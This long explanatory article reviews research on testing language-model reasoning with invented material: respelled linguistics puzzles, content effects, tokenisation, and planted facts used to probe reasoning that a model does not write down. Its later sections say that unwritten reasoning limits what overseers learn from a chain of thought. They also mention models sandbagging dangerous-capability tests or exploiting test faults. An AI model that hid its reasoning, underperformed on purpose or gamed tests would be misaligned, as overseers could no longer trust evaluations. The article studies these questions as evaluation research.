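A lower score on invented material can come from weak reasoning, but people also tend to lose points when researchers only make a puzzle look stranger. On six puzzles that researchers gave to both people and models, the models that reason at length before answering lost about as many points as people did.

### Respelling a language without changing its grammar

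The six puzzles come from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, then asks for more translations. The examples contain everything a solver needs to work out the rules. But a language model may already know the language, as GPT-5 knows Welsh, and can then translate without working out the rules.

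To remove this advantage in *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) respelled the foreign words by swapping letters throughout each puzzle. They also renamed the language "Language X" and removed hints about where people speak it. Random swaps would ruin many puzzles, so specialists wrote rules for which letters could be swapped in each one.

Turkish shows why this matters. The vowel in its ending for "without", like the English "-less", depends on the last vowel of the word before it. The respelled words below are only an illustration.

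| Last vowel of the word | Ending | Turkish example | Respelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | evsiz (homeless) | okmut |
| o or u | -suz | tuzsuz (saltless) | rütmüt |
| ö or ü | -süz | gözsüz (eyeless) | batmıt |
| a or ı | -sız | kansız (bloodless) | gevmit |

The four pairs of vowels differ in lip shape and tongue position. This respelling moves each pair as a unit, so e and i become o and u. The ending still has u after o and ı after a, so a solver can find the rule as before. If the respelling had exchanged only i and u, the ending would have u after e and i after o, and the solver would have to learn an arbitrary list instead of a pattern.

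The team also did not respell borrowed words that help solvers get started. In a puzzle about Taa, many contestants had guessed that "bòkòsè" meant "box", and respelling it would have hidden that clue.

The 82 original problems and up to six respellings of each gave 6,995 sub-questions. Answers had to match the key exactly. The best scores fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48 on the respelled ones, a familiarity gap of 11 points and an error ratio of about 1.3.

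### What the models had lost

Some of the drop occurs because respelling makes it harder for models to use what they already know of the languages. When Khouja and colleagues removed the example phrases, which made the puzzles impossible to solve by reasoning, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right but only 2% of the respelled ones. For example, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" directly into Welsh. Respelling also lowered scores most in widely spoken languages. Scores fell by 59 points on a Japanese puzzle and by the same amount on a Finnish one. At the two hardest levels, the drop tended to be larger for languages with more speakers.

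Memorised solutions cannot explain all of the drop, because respelling also lowered scores on five problems from the 2025 competition that nobody had yet published online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 25% to 20%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 25% to 15%, GPT-4o from 16% to 9% and o3-mini from 10% to 8%. Five problems are too few to measure the drop precisely, but it was similar to the drop on the older puzzles. The models may have known something about these languages too, or the respelled text may just have been harder to read.

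### The same puzzles with 172 people

People who don't know a language can't use knowledge of it to solve either version of a puzzle, so if scores are lower on the respelled version, the strangeness of the text should be the cause. Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 university graduates online who spoke only English. They randomly gave each person the original or the respelled version of one of six fairly easy puzzles, with up to 45 minutes to solve it. The average score was 5.7 points lower on the respelled puzzles (16.0%) than on the originals (21.7%).

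That figure is very uncertain. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was 4.1% in one statistical test and 5.9% in another that allowed for differences between the puzzles. The published margin of error runs from no drop to a drop of about 12 points. The puzzles were also too hard for many participants, only half of whom scored above the roughly 9% expected from guessing. On two of the six puzzles, people did slightly better with the respelled version.

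Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that the same steps still solved the respelled puzzles. Khouja and colleagues suspect that the strange spellings discouraged people from trying as hard. Participants given the respelled puzzles did spend less time on them, but this difference could be due to chance. Knowledge of English may have helped with one of the original puzzles, which included the Latin words "populum" and "urbs".

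People don't always do worse on reworked puzzles. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) found no drop in human performance from original linguistics puzzles to synthetic ones in a different format.

*LingOly-TOO* reports two sets of model scores on the same six puzzles, and they lead to different conclusions. In the appendix, the models' average falls from 27.8% to 15.0%, or 12.8 points. That is more than twice the human drop, so unfamiliar text would explain less than half of it. In the main text, the average falls from 45% to 37%, and the models trained to reason lose only 5.8 points. By these figures, the reasoning models lost no more than people who didn't know the languages.

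### Believable, unbelievable and nonsense arguments

Human reasoning also depends on content, even when the words are spelled normally. Suppose that all students read and that some people who read also write essays. Many people will wrongly agree that some students must therefore write essays, although the essay writers may all be non-students. People are much less likely to make this mistake if we replace "write essays" with "are professors", even though the logic is the same. Psychologists call this a content effect.

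Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and several models new arguments with believable conclusions, unbelievable conclusions or nonsense words. Both people and models tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid. With nonsense words, both leaned slightly towards calling the argument valid, though most still responded somewhat to the logic.

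Replacing familiar words with nonsense can raise a score as well as lower it. If an argument is valid and its conclusion is true, someone who checks only whether the conclusion is true will get the right answer without reasoning. If the argument is invalid but its conclusion is true, the same habit gives the wrong answer, and nonsense words may improve the score. A test that compares nonsense only with valid arguments for true conclusions will therefore exaggerate how much reasoning depends on familiar content. The early wumpus puzzles showed something similar, since InstructGPT did better with true statements about animals than with invented words, but not with false statements about animals.

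Lampinen and colleagues also used a card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, you must turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. People do better when the rule is about something familiar, such as the legal drinking age. In this study, people's overall accuracy was not clearly better than chance, and the models generally did better than people.

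Lampinen and colleagues argue that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models, and may always depend somewhat on content. This is a good reason not to conclude from a lower score that a model can't reason at all, since by the same standard most people couldn't either. But an error is still bad reasoning even when it is common, as when someone turns over the 3.

Content effects can also shrink greatly when a model writes out its reasoning. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested models on arguments about familiar categories such as dogs and cats. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged these arguments correctly.

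| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |

When the model answered at once, a misleading conclusion lowered its score by 39 points on valid arguments and 31 on invalid ones, an average of 35. When it reasoned first, the average drop was about 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model, reasoning first reduced the average drop from 21 points to 1. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the directions for "valid" and "true" in the models' internal activity were similar, and that adding the direction for "true" could change a judgement about validity. The models could evidently distinguish validity from truth much better when they worked through the argument.

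### How much should a sound reasoner lose?

A solver that sometimes makes mistakes can score lower on unfamiliar text without changing its method, so it shouldn't be held to the standard of a program that applies rules equally well to any labels. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and a solver gets each one right 98% of the time. It will solve the whole puzzle 82% of the time. If strange spellings raise its error rate from 2% to 3% per step, its success rate will fall to 74%, even though it uses the same method.

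A fairer standard is the drop among solvers who had no relevant knowledge. In the human trial, that drop was about 6 points, although the true figure could be close to zero or twice as large. People lost 26% of their correct answers, while the best model scores on the full set of puzzles fell by 19%, from 0.59 to 0.48. A fall of that size is therefore not enough by itself to demonstrate a failure of reasoning. The comparison doesn't show that people are more sensitive to respelling, because the two figures come from different puzzles and very different starting levels.

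The number of points people lost may still be the wrong allowance to make for a model. If people lost points because they gave up early, a model has no obvious reason to lose them too. But a model receives the respelled words as tokens, which may make them harder for it to read than for people.

### How a made-up word reaches a model

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, give some examples of how GPT-4o's tokeniser splits words.

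| Word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| glass | glass |
| glisten | g + listen |
| mesetta (made up) | mes + etta |
| silargloipe (made up) | sil + arg + lo + ipe |

Tokenizers split some real words into parts, which can be misleading, like the "listening" in "glistening". Invented words can also split in useful places. The "-etta" in "mesetta" is an Italian ending that means "small". But "silargloipe" becomes four fragments that reveal little about what the word might mean.

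Chen and colleagues asked five models to choose which of two made-up words was closer in meaning to a real Italian word, and compared their choices with those of 60 native speakers. The models agreed with individual speakers between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. A much simpler program that represents words by their overlapping groups of letters agreed with the speakers 66.3% of the time. When the options were real words and the target was made up, the best models did about as well as the program.

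The comparison favours the program somewhat, because the original researchers had used it to select the words. People also disagreed a good deal, so even a perfect imitation of the majority would often have been wrong. But the results suggest that the spelling of a made-up word gives people hints that models miss. Two versions of a test could therefore be equally hard for people but not for models.

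### Does awkward splitting lower scores?

The most direct way to find out is to keep the text the same and change only how it is divided into tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues did this on 20 standard tests in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). They split words at random places or into single characters, then measured how much of its usual performance each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
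|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting words awkwardly did some harm, but the strongest of these small models lost less than a tenth of its performance. However, the words themselves were familiar, so the models could often work out what they were from the unfamiliar pieces. They couldn't do this with a made-up word, so the results show the effect of splitting but not of novelty.

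Khouja and colleagues tried a similar change on Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model. They either put a dash between the letters of each foreign word or made every letter a separate token. If poor tokenization had caused the drop, these changes should have raised the scores on the respelled puzzles.

| How the foreign words reached the model | Original | Respelled | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 |
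| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 |

The scores on the respelled puzzles fell instead, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokens alone cannot explain the drop. This evidence is weak because it comes from one model that failed more than nine in ten questions even in the best condition, which leaves little room to detect an effect. Separated letters are also unusual input, and *Broken Tokens?* shows that some models handle them badly. The number of questions with unusable answers rose from 32 to about 290 out of 10,765.

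The gap between the original and respelled puzzles also narrowed, mainly because scores on the originals fell. The usual tokens may therefore have been helping with the real languages. They could help by being easier for the model to read or by giving it access to what it knows about the language, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

### When better splits give away part of the answer

In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) found that models could score considerably higher on linguistics puzzles when spaces separated the meaningful parts of words, as if "helplessness" were written "help less ness". They tested this on nine puzzles that models had done badly on, and left the tokeniser unchanged. Llama3-70B's average score rose from about 27% to 50%. On a puzzle about Kutenai, a language of western North America, its score rose from 40% to 100%.

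Choudhary and colleagues take this as a sign that tokenisers should suit the language better. But they used each language's grammar and the puzzle's answers to decide where to put the spaces, and working out where words divide is a large part of solving such a puzzle. The spaces may have helped mostly as a hint. When Khouja and colleagues gave four models the solution steps as hints for two respelled puzzles, the models' average score rose from 0.66 to 0.76.

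A useful control would be to split the same words into the same number of parts, but in the wrong places. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026) describes one for Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. "Sumulat" and "sinulat" are both forms of "sulat", which means "write", with "um" or "in" inserted after the first letter. The control removes a different stretch of letters from each word, so what remains usually has no common root. If a model did as well with the wrong splits as with the right ones, the improvement would come from the shorter pieces, but if only the right splits helped, it would come from the information in them. According to the paper, the control also changes the length and position of the pieces, so the comparison isn't perfect.

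### Numbers in groups of three

The clearest evidence that the way text is split into tokens can cause errors that look like weak reasoning comes from arithmetic. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenisers split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. In the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the groups in the answer don't line up with those in the question. Adding commas makes the groups start from the right.

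| Groups start from | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| The right | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups in the same position, apart from any carrying. For example, 080 and 456 make 536. Accuracy on sums of this size rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

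Commas also make numbers look more familiar, and they add tokens, which gives a model more computation before it answers. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations on GPT-3.5 and found that the position of the splits mattered instead. Unusual separators such as "#" worked about as well as commas, so familiarity wasn't the reason. Separators that grouped digits from the left did not help, even though they made the prompt just as long in tokens.

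The errors were also very regular. When the answer had more digits than either number and the digits were grouped from the left, GPT-3.5 was right only 8% of the time. In nearly all of its wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. When it first rewrote the problem with commas, it did almost as well as when it was given the commas, so it could add the numbers but needed them in a suitable form.

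These models are from 2023, and many others read numbers one digit at a time, which avoids the problem. But Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped from the right. The larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic* could therefore have lowered some models' scores because they were split awkwardly, as well as because they required longer calculations.

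Researchers can also be too quick to blame tokenisation for a model's errors. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. Sometimes a model returned the same word in different tokens, for example "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Ayoobi and colleagues argue that the model treated the new tokens as a new word. That may be true in some cases, but the marked words stood in brackets. A model that copies a word without its brackets may put a space before it, which changes the token in many tokenisers.

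### Separating the possible causes

Strange spelling and awkward tokens make an invented version of a problem harder to read, but the problem itself may also be harder. It may require more steps, such as counting along a reordered alphabet, or leave out a clue. Either change would slow down even a program that doesn't use the names. Each possible cause of a lower score therefore needs its own control.

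| Possible cause of a drop | Control | Sign that it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The text looks strange | Test people who know neither version | People lose about as much as the model |
| The tokens are awkward | Keep the number of tokens the same and move the splits | The score changes with the splits |
| One renaming was unlucky | Use several random renamings | Scores differ widely between renamings |
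| The model has lost useful knowledge | Add a version that looks natural but is equally new | The model does badly on that version too |
| The problem is harder | Count the steps in both versions | The new version needs more steps |

Testing a model on several respelled versions of a puzzle is useful only if researchers allow for ordinary variation between attempts. Khouja and colleagues report that GPT-5's score falls to 0.29 when they count only its worst result on each question across the versions, which they treat as a measure of robustness. But a model that has an 80% chance of getting a question right each time will get it right six times in a row only 26% of the time, even if the spelling makes no difference. To show that the respellings caused the inconsistency, the team would have to give GPT-5 the original puzzle as many times and again count only the worst result on each question.

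Few studies include a version of the test that is as new to the model as the invented one but looks natural, which can separate the effect of novelty from the effect of strange text. For a linguistics puzzle, this could be an invented language with ordinary-looking words. Languages with few speakers come close, since their original spelling is natural but models have seen little of them. On the harder puzzles in *LingOly-TOO*, respelling lowered scores less in these languages than in widely spoken ones. If strange text were the main cause, scores should have fallen about equally in both, so this result suggests that respelling kept models from using what they already knew about the widely spoken languages.

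In Obadinma and Zhu's planning test, DeepSeek-R1 did much worse on Blocksworld with random English words as names. Awkward tokenization can't explain much of that drop, since English words cause few such problems, but the words' meanings may have misled the model.

A small drop can also be hard to interpret, because the model may have recognised the problem despite its new names, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with Sokoban.

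### A failure of reasoning or a loss of help?

Those who see the drop as a reasoning failure can point out that the respelled puzzles still contain everything needed to solve them, and that the instructions tell the model to use only that information. A model that worked out the original answer from the examples should usually be able to do the same after a respelling. If it can't, its first answer probably depended on something else. The drop on the unpublished problems supports this view because the models could not have memorised those solutions. Khouja and colleagues also read some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and found that it sometimes repeated an analysis of the same puzzle and reached a different conclusion. On this view, the 0.48 is a better guide than the 0.59 to how a model will do on a new kind of problem.

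The opposing argument is that the drop reflects an inflated original score more than weak reasoning. A Japanese speaker would find the Japanese puzzle trivial and the respelled version difficult, but that wouldn't show that the speaker reasons worse than someone who found both difficult. Knowing Japanese made the first score too high, and respelling corrected it. The size of the drop is also a poor guide to ability, since o3-mini had the smallest drop on the unpublished problems but the lowest scores.

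The opposing argument fits the evidence better, at least for models that reason before answering. Their scores on the six shared puzzles dropped about as much as people's did, and the largest drops were in languages the models knew well. To judge how well a model reasons, researchers should compare its score on the new puzzles with people's scores on the same puzzles. On the respelled versions, people averaged 16%, while the models averaged 15% or 37%, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. The human average is a low standard, since most of the people were beginners and many found the puzzles nearly impossible.

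A later study, *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), reports a much stronger result. Members of the official jury of the International Linguistics Olympiad graded models on that year's new problems, using the same criteria as for human contestants. Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal. Models may have known something about some of the languages, but the study found that this did not help them significantly. The problems kept their original spelling, so the result doesn't show how much Opus 4.8's score would drop if they were respelled.

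## Can planted facts reveal reasoning that a model does not write down?

Planted facts can reveal unwritten reasoning, because a model that combines an invented fact with another fact cannot have stored the answer beforehand. Models sometimes combine an invented fact with a fact they had already learned, but they usually fail to combine two invented facts that they learned separately, even when they can recall both.

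People often read a model's written steps, known as its chain of thought, to check what it is doing. They will learn less from these steps if the model can do important parts of its reasoning without writing them down.

### A question with a missing link

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, planted facts by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. One example stated that Russ is married to Hay, and a separate one stated that Hay was born in Showing. The researchers then asked the model which city Russ's spouse was born in and told it to reply with only the answer. The model had to get from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing, and no training text mentioned both Russ and Showing.

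A wrong answer is hard to interpret without two checks. The model must state each fact correctly when asked directly, and it must correctly answer the question that combines them when allowed to write out the steps. If it passes both checks but fails when it has to answer immediately, it probably has trouble combining the facts without writing out the steps.

Questions about real facts can allow shortcuts, where a model reaches the answer without working through the intermediate steps. A model can name Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without first identifying John Lennon, because texts about the song often mention her. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United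 States, which is also Johansson's country, so a model could answer correctly without knowing her birth year or anything about the Olympics.

### What models do with a single planted fact

Some of the first experiments used invented chatbots. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven of them, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin's replies. They then asked how Pangolin would answer "What's the weather like today?" To pass, the model had to reply in German, although the prompt didn't mention the language.

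Training on 300 copies of each description had no clear effect. After training on 300 different wordings instead, GPT-3 behaved correctly 17% of the time on average across the seven chatbots, up from about 2% before fine-tuning. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model also had to recall which chatbot the company made. The best model scored 9%.

These averages are low, but a model is very unlikely to answer an English question in German by accident. The team also ran a controlled test with two fine-tuned copies of a small model, one with the Pangolin descriptions in its training data and one without. They then rewarded both copies for writing positive film reviews, and gave a much larger reward for writing in German. The copy trained on the descriptions was soon replying in German 88% of the time, while the other never learned to earn the larger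 reward.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a limit when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, for example that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. The training text always gave the description first for some facts and the name first for others. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
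|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The first row slightly exaggerates the contrast because its second question asks for a whole description, which is harder to match exactly than a name. It is fairer to compare the two cases where the answer is a name, and the difference there is just as large (96.7% versus 0.0%). The model also gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

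Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so GPT-3's failure doesn't show that they lack the logic. The problem lies in what they can retrieve after training. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. That comparison is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in the training data.

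Later work found that the curse depends on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, which has a different training objective, on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports large improvements from also training models on text in reverse order, with names left intact.

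Such successes may not involve inferring one direction from the other. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that reversal worked only if the model had to predict, during training, the name it would later have to supply. The model also seemed to store the two directions separately. A model that answers the reversed question may therefore have learned two facts, much as a child may know both "glass" and "glasses" without knowing the plural rule.

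### Two planted facts, or one planted and one real

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 sets of facts like those about Russ and Hay. For 450 of them, the training data also included the combined question with its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, in 30 different wordings.

All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and did well on the 243 unseen combinations when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The researchers could also check the probabilities that Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to the correct cities. These were about the same as the probabilities for cities picked at random from the test, so these two models weren't narrowly missing the answer.

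The order in which a model's layers store facts does not seem to fully explain these failures. A model can look up Hay's birthplace only after it has found Hay, so it would fail if the birthplace were stored in an earlier layer than the marriage. But if facts were stored at random, the order would be right about half the time, and the models failed much more than half the time. Llama 3 8B also failed when the researchers forced it to store the two kinds of fact in the right order.

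The model did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. The document always mentioned Russ before Showing, so training may have just linked the two names, as Balesni and colleagues themselves suggest.

The best evidence of unwritten reasoning comes from a test that combines invented and real facts. Researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, and then asked it who created her favourite language. To answer, the model had to combine the planted fact with one from its original training, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled over 99% of the planted facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly.

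No text could have linked Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky, so the model must have used Scala, or some representation of it, as an intermediate step. Some of the other questions may be weaker tests. One planted fact says Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, but Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess facts about the country from the name alone. Asking the same questions before the fine-tuning would show how much such hints help.

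These results show that relying on a single kind of test can lead to the wrong conclusion. Someone who tested only real facts might credit a model with reasoning when it had used a shortcut. Testing only pairs of planted facts might instead lead them to conclude that models cannot combine facts without writing out their reasoning, which the Scala questions disprove.

### Why two known facts may fail to combine

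In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial facts. The models learned every individual fact and saw some of the two-step questions. They answered new two-step questions correctly if the second fact had already served as the second step in another question. Otherwise, they stayed near chance, however long they trained.

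This happens because different layers learn different steps. When a model learns that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers learn to retrieve "Showing" and its upper layers learn only to pass it on to the output. In the question about Russ's spouse, the lower layers have to retrieve "Hay" first, so the upper layers would have to retrieve the birthplace, which they have never learned to do for this fact.

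This could also explain why Llama 3 8B succeeded with Scala. In the fully invented test, Hay's birthplace had never served as a second step. Facts about Scala may often have served as one in the original training, whenever a text referred to the language indirectly. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference, and nobody has tested this explanation on their data.

Zhang and colleagues largely solved the problem in their small models by running the text through the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use the lookups learned for the first. This fix may not work with ordinary training. In Zhang and Chen (2026), *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, both a standard model and one with repeated layers answered almost none of the comparable questions. Two versions of a new design answered them almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When trained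 to predict every token, as language models are, the design improved at first and then got worse, although it could still recall both facts.

### Do planted facts behave like ordinary ones?

Researchers have found at least one weakness, the reversal curse, in facts from both fine-tuning and ordinary training. But models seem to have more trouble using the fine-tuned facts. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traces this to the way fine-tuning stores a fact.

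Suppose a model learns from fine-tuning that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. It can name her country, but when asked for that country's head of state, it may name the head of state of her old country or just answer "Japan". Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to say "Japan" at the right moment without making it treat the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" as a reference to Japan.

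To test this, Shi recorded the model's internal activity as it read the new country's name in a neutral sentence, then copied that activity into the question at the phrase that referred to the country. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Copying in the activity for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could evidently take the second step once it was given the new country.

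Shi then changed the training so that the phrase would produce this internal activity by itself, and repeated the half-invented test of Balesni and colleagues.

| Half-invented questions answered correctly | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 11% | 17% |
| After the changed training | 41% | 49% |
| Real thing named in the question, so only one step needed | 66% | 67% |

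So ordinary fine-tuning can make a model look much worse at combining facts than it is. The result doesn't explain the failure with Russ and Hay, though. Shi's method relies on the model already having a useful internal pattern for the middle item, such as Japan or Scala, and the model knew nothing about Hay before fine-tuning.

Shi also compared fine-tuned facts with the facts they replaced. Three models answered between 51% and 54% of two-step questions about their original facts, but only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning had changed one of the facts. Shortcuts may explain part of the difference. The original facts are real, so a question's first item and its answer may have appeared together in the training data, while a newly invented combination would not have.

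A failure with planted facts is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do with knowledge from its original training.

### Facts that no document states

A model can also work out a fact that its training data only implies. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. A single distance places the city somewhere on a circle, but several together fix its location, in this case Paris.

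None of the examples named the hidden city or mentioned anything about it except its position. When asked which city the label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food. All known cities in the training data were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't name a close neighbour.

The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. A model with only a rough idea of the location could easily guess such famous cities, so less prominent ones would have made a stricter test. In another task, the model learned from input-output examples that an unnamed function added 14, and could then write out the function's definition. It did poorly when the examples came from a mixture of two functions without labels.

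This unwritten reasoning differs from the kind needed for the question about Russ's spouse. Fine-tuning on thousands of distances gradually adjusted the model until it could predict them, and an internal location for City 50337 would have helped. Much of the reasoning may have happened during fine-tuning, before anyone asked a question. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the same task when it had to answer at once from up to 200 examples in its prompt.

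### How far newer models get without writing

The planted-fact experiments mostly used small or older models. For newer models, the best evidence comes from unusual combinations of real facts and from invented facts placed in the prompt.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon, so a shortcut is much less likely than in the question about "Imagine". An invented fact would still rule out a shortcut more firmly.

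Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones right when meaningless extra text followed each question, and 46% and 18% without it. GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance with four steps. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off in the normal way, so Greenblatt marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

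In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared facts in memory with facts in the prompt. They built chains of real facts, such as a film's director and the director's year of birth, and used a chain in the memory test only if the model knew every fact in it. In another version, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains. The table shows results for open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning switched off.

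| Facts to combine | From memory | In the prompt, invented names | In the prompt, real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% | – |
| 4 | 12% or less | 81% (Kimi) | – |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% | 36–71% |

The models never failed on two-fact questions when the prompt supplied the facts, even though the names were new. This looks like a clear advance on early 2025, when *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues) reported that models tended to guess if the prompt also contained distracting statements. But ordinary training doesn't easily produce this ability. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got at most about half of some very simple two-step questions right, where guessing would get a third.

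The models also did much worse on another kind of invented material. Detkov and colleagues gave them a list of links between points with random two-letter labels and asked for a point exactly two links from a given one. The three models found such a point 9% to 40% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain of facts, because each point has several links and the model must exclude any point that is also a direct neighbour.

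With chains of six facts and no written steps, real names raised the scores from 4–29% to 36–71%, probably because the models could rely on memory when they failed to follow the chain. *SynthWorlds* did not find this kind of familiarity gap. Models with the right documents did at least as well there with invented names as with real ones, but the questions needed no more than four facts.

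## What can these tests show about dangerous capabilities?

A model that succeeds on invented material may be able to help with harmful problems that nobody has published. Failure provides little reassurance, because some kinds of harm require only knowledge that the model can recall.

Researchers who study reasoning use invented stimuli to keep recall out of their tests. These tests therefore miss part of the danger, because someone who wants to make a known poison can use the method whether the model works it out or remembers it.

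A model that has memorised the answers to a safety test can help with those questions and little else, so memorisation makes it look more dangerous than it is. Background knowledge, however, is a real source of risk, because a model that has learned a lot about laboratory methods can help with problems it has never seen. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore need questions that are new but still let the model use what it knows. By contrast, *SynthWorlds* and the planning tests with random names were designed to make that knowledge hard to use.

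| Familiar tasks | Invented tasks | What the scores suggest about risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model can pass on known methods and may help to develop new ones |
| High | Low | It can still pass on known methods, but is less likely to help with new ones |
| Low | High | It lacks the facts, but may be able to use them if someone supplies them |
| Low | Low | There is little sign of risk, provided the model was trying and the tests were fair |

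A model that does well only on invented tasks may still be dangerous, because a web search or a textbook could supply what it doesn't know about the real hazard. In *SynthWorlds*, models that had the right documents reasoned about unknown places at least as well as about real ones.

Two low scores can also mislead, because the model may have refused to answer or done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A high score is harder to fake, although a model can sometimes get one by exploiting a fault in the test.

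### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), a document about the model's abilities and risks, sets one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

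Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the first threshold, as a precaution, but judges that the model has not reached the second. A test of pure reasoning could not support the first judgement, because a model can reach that threshold largely through recall.

Part of the evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. Of these, 172 include images. The report's score for its own model, Beam, covers only the other 107, so it isn't comparable with scores on the full test.

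Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), while experts averaged 0.221. Small differences between models mean little, because a change in testing software can reverse them. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 before Anthropic updated its testing software, and Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 afterward.

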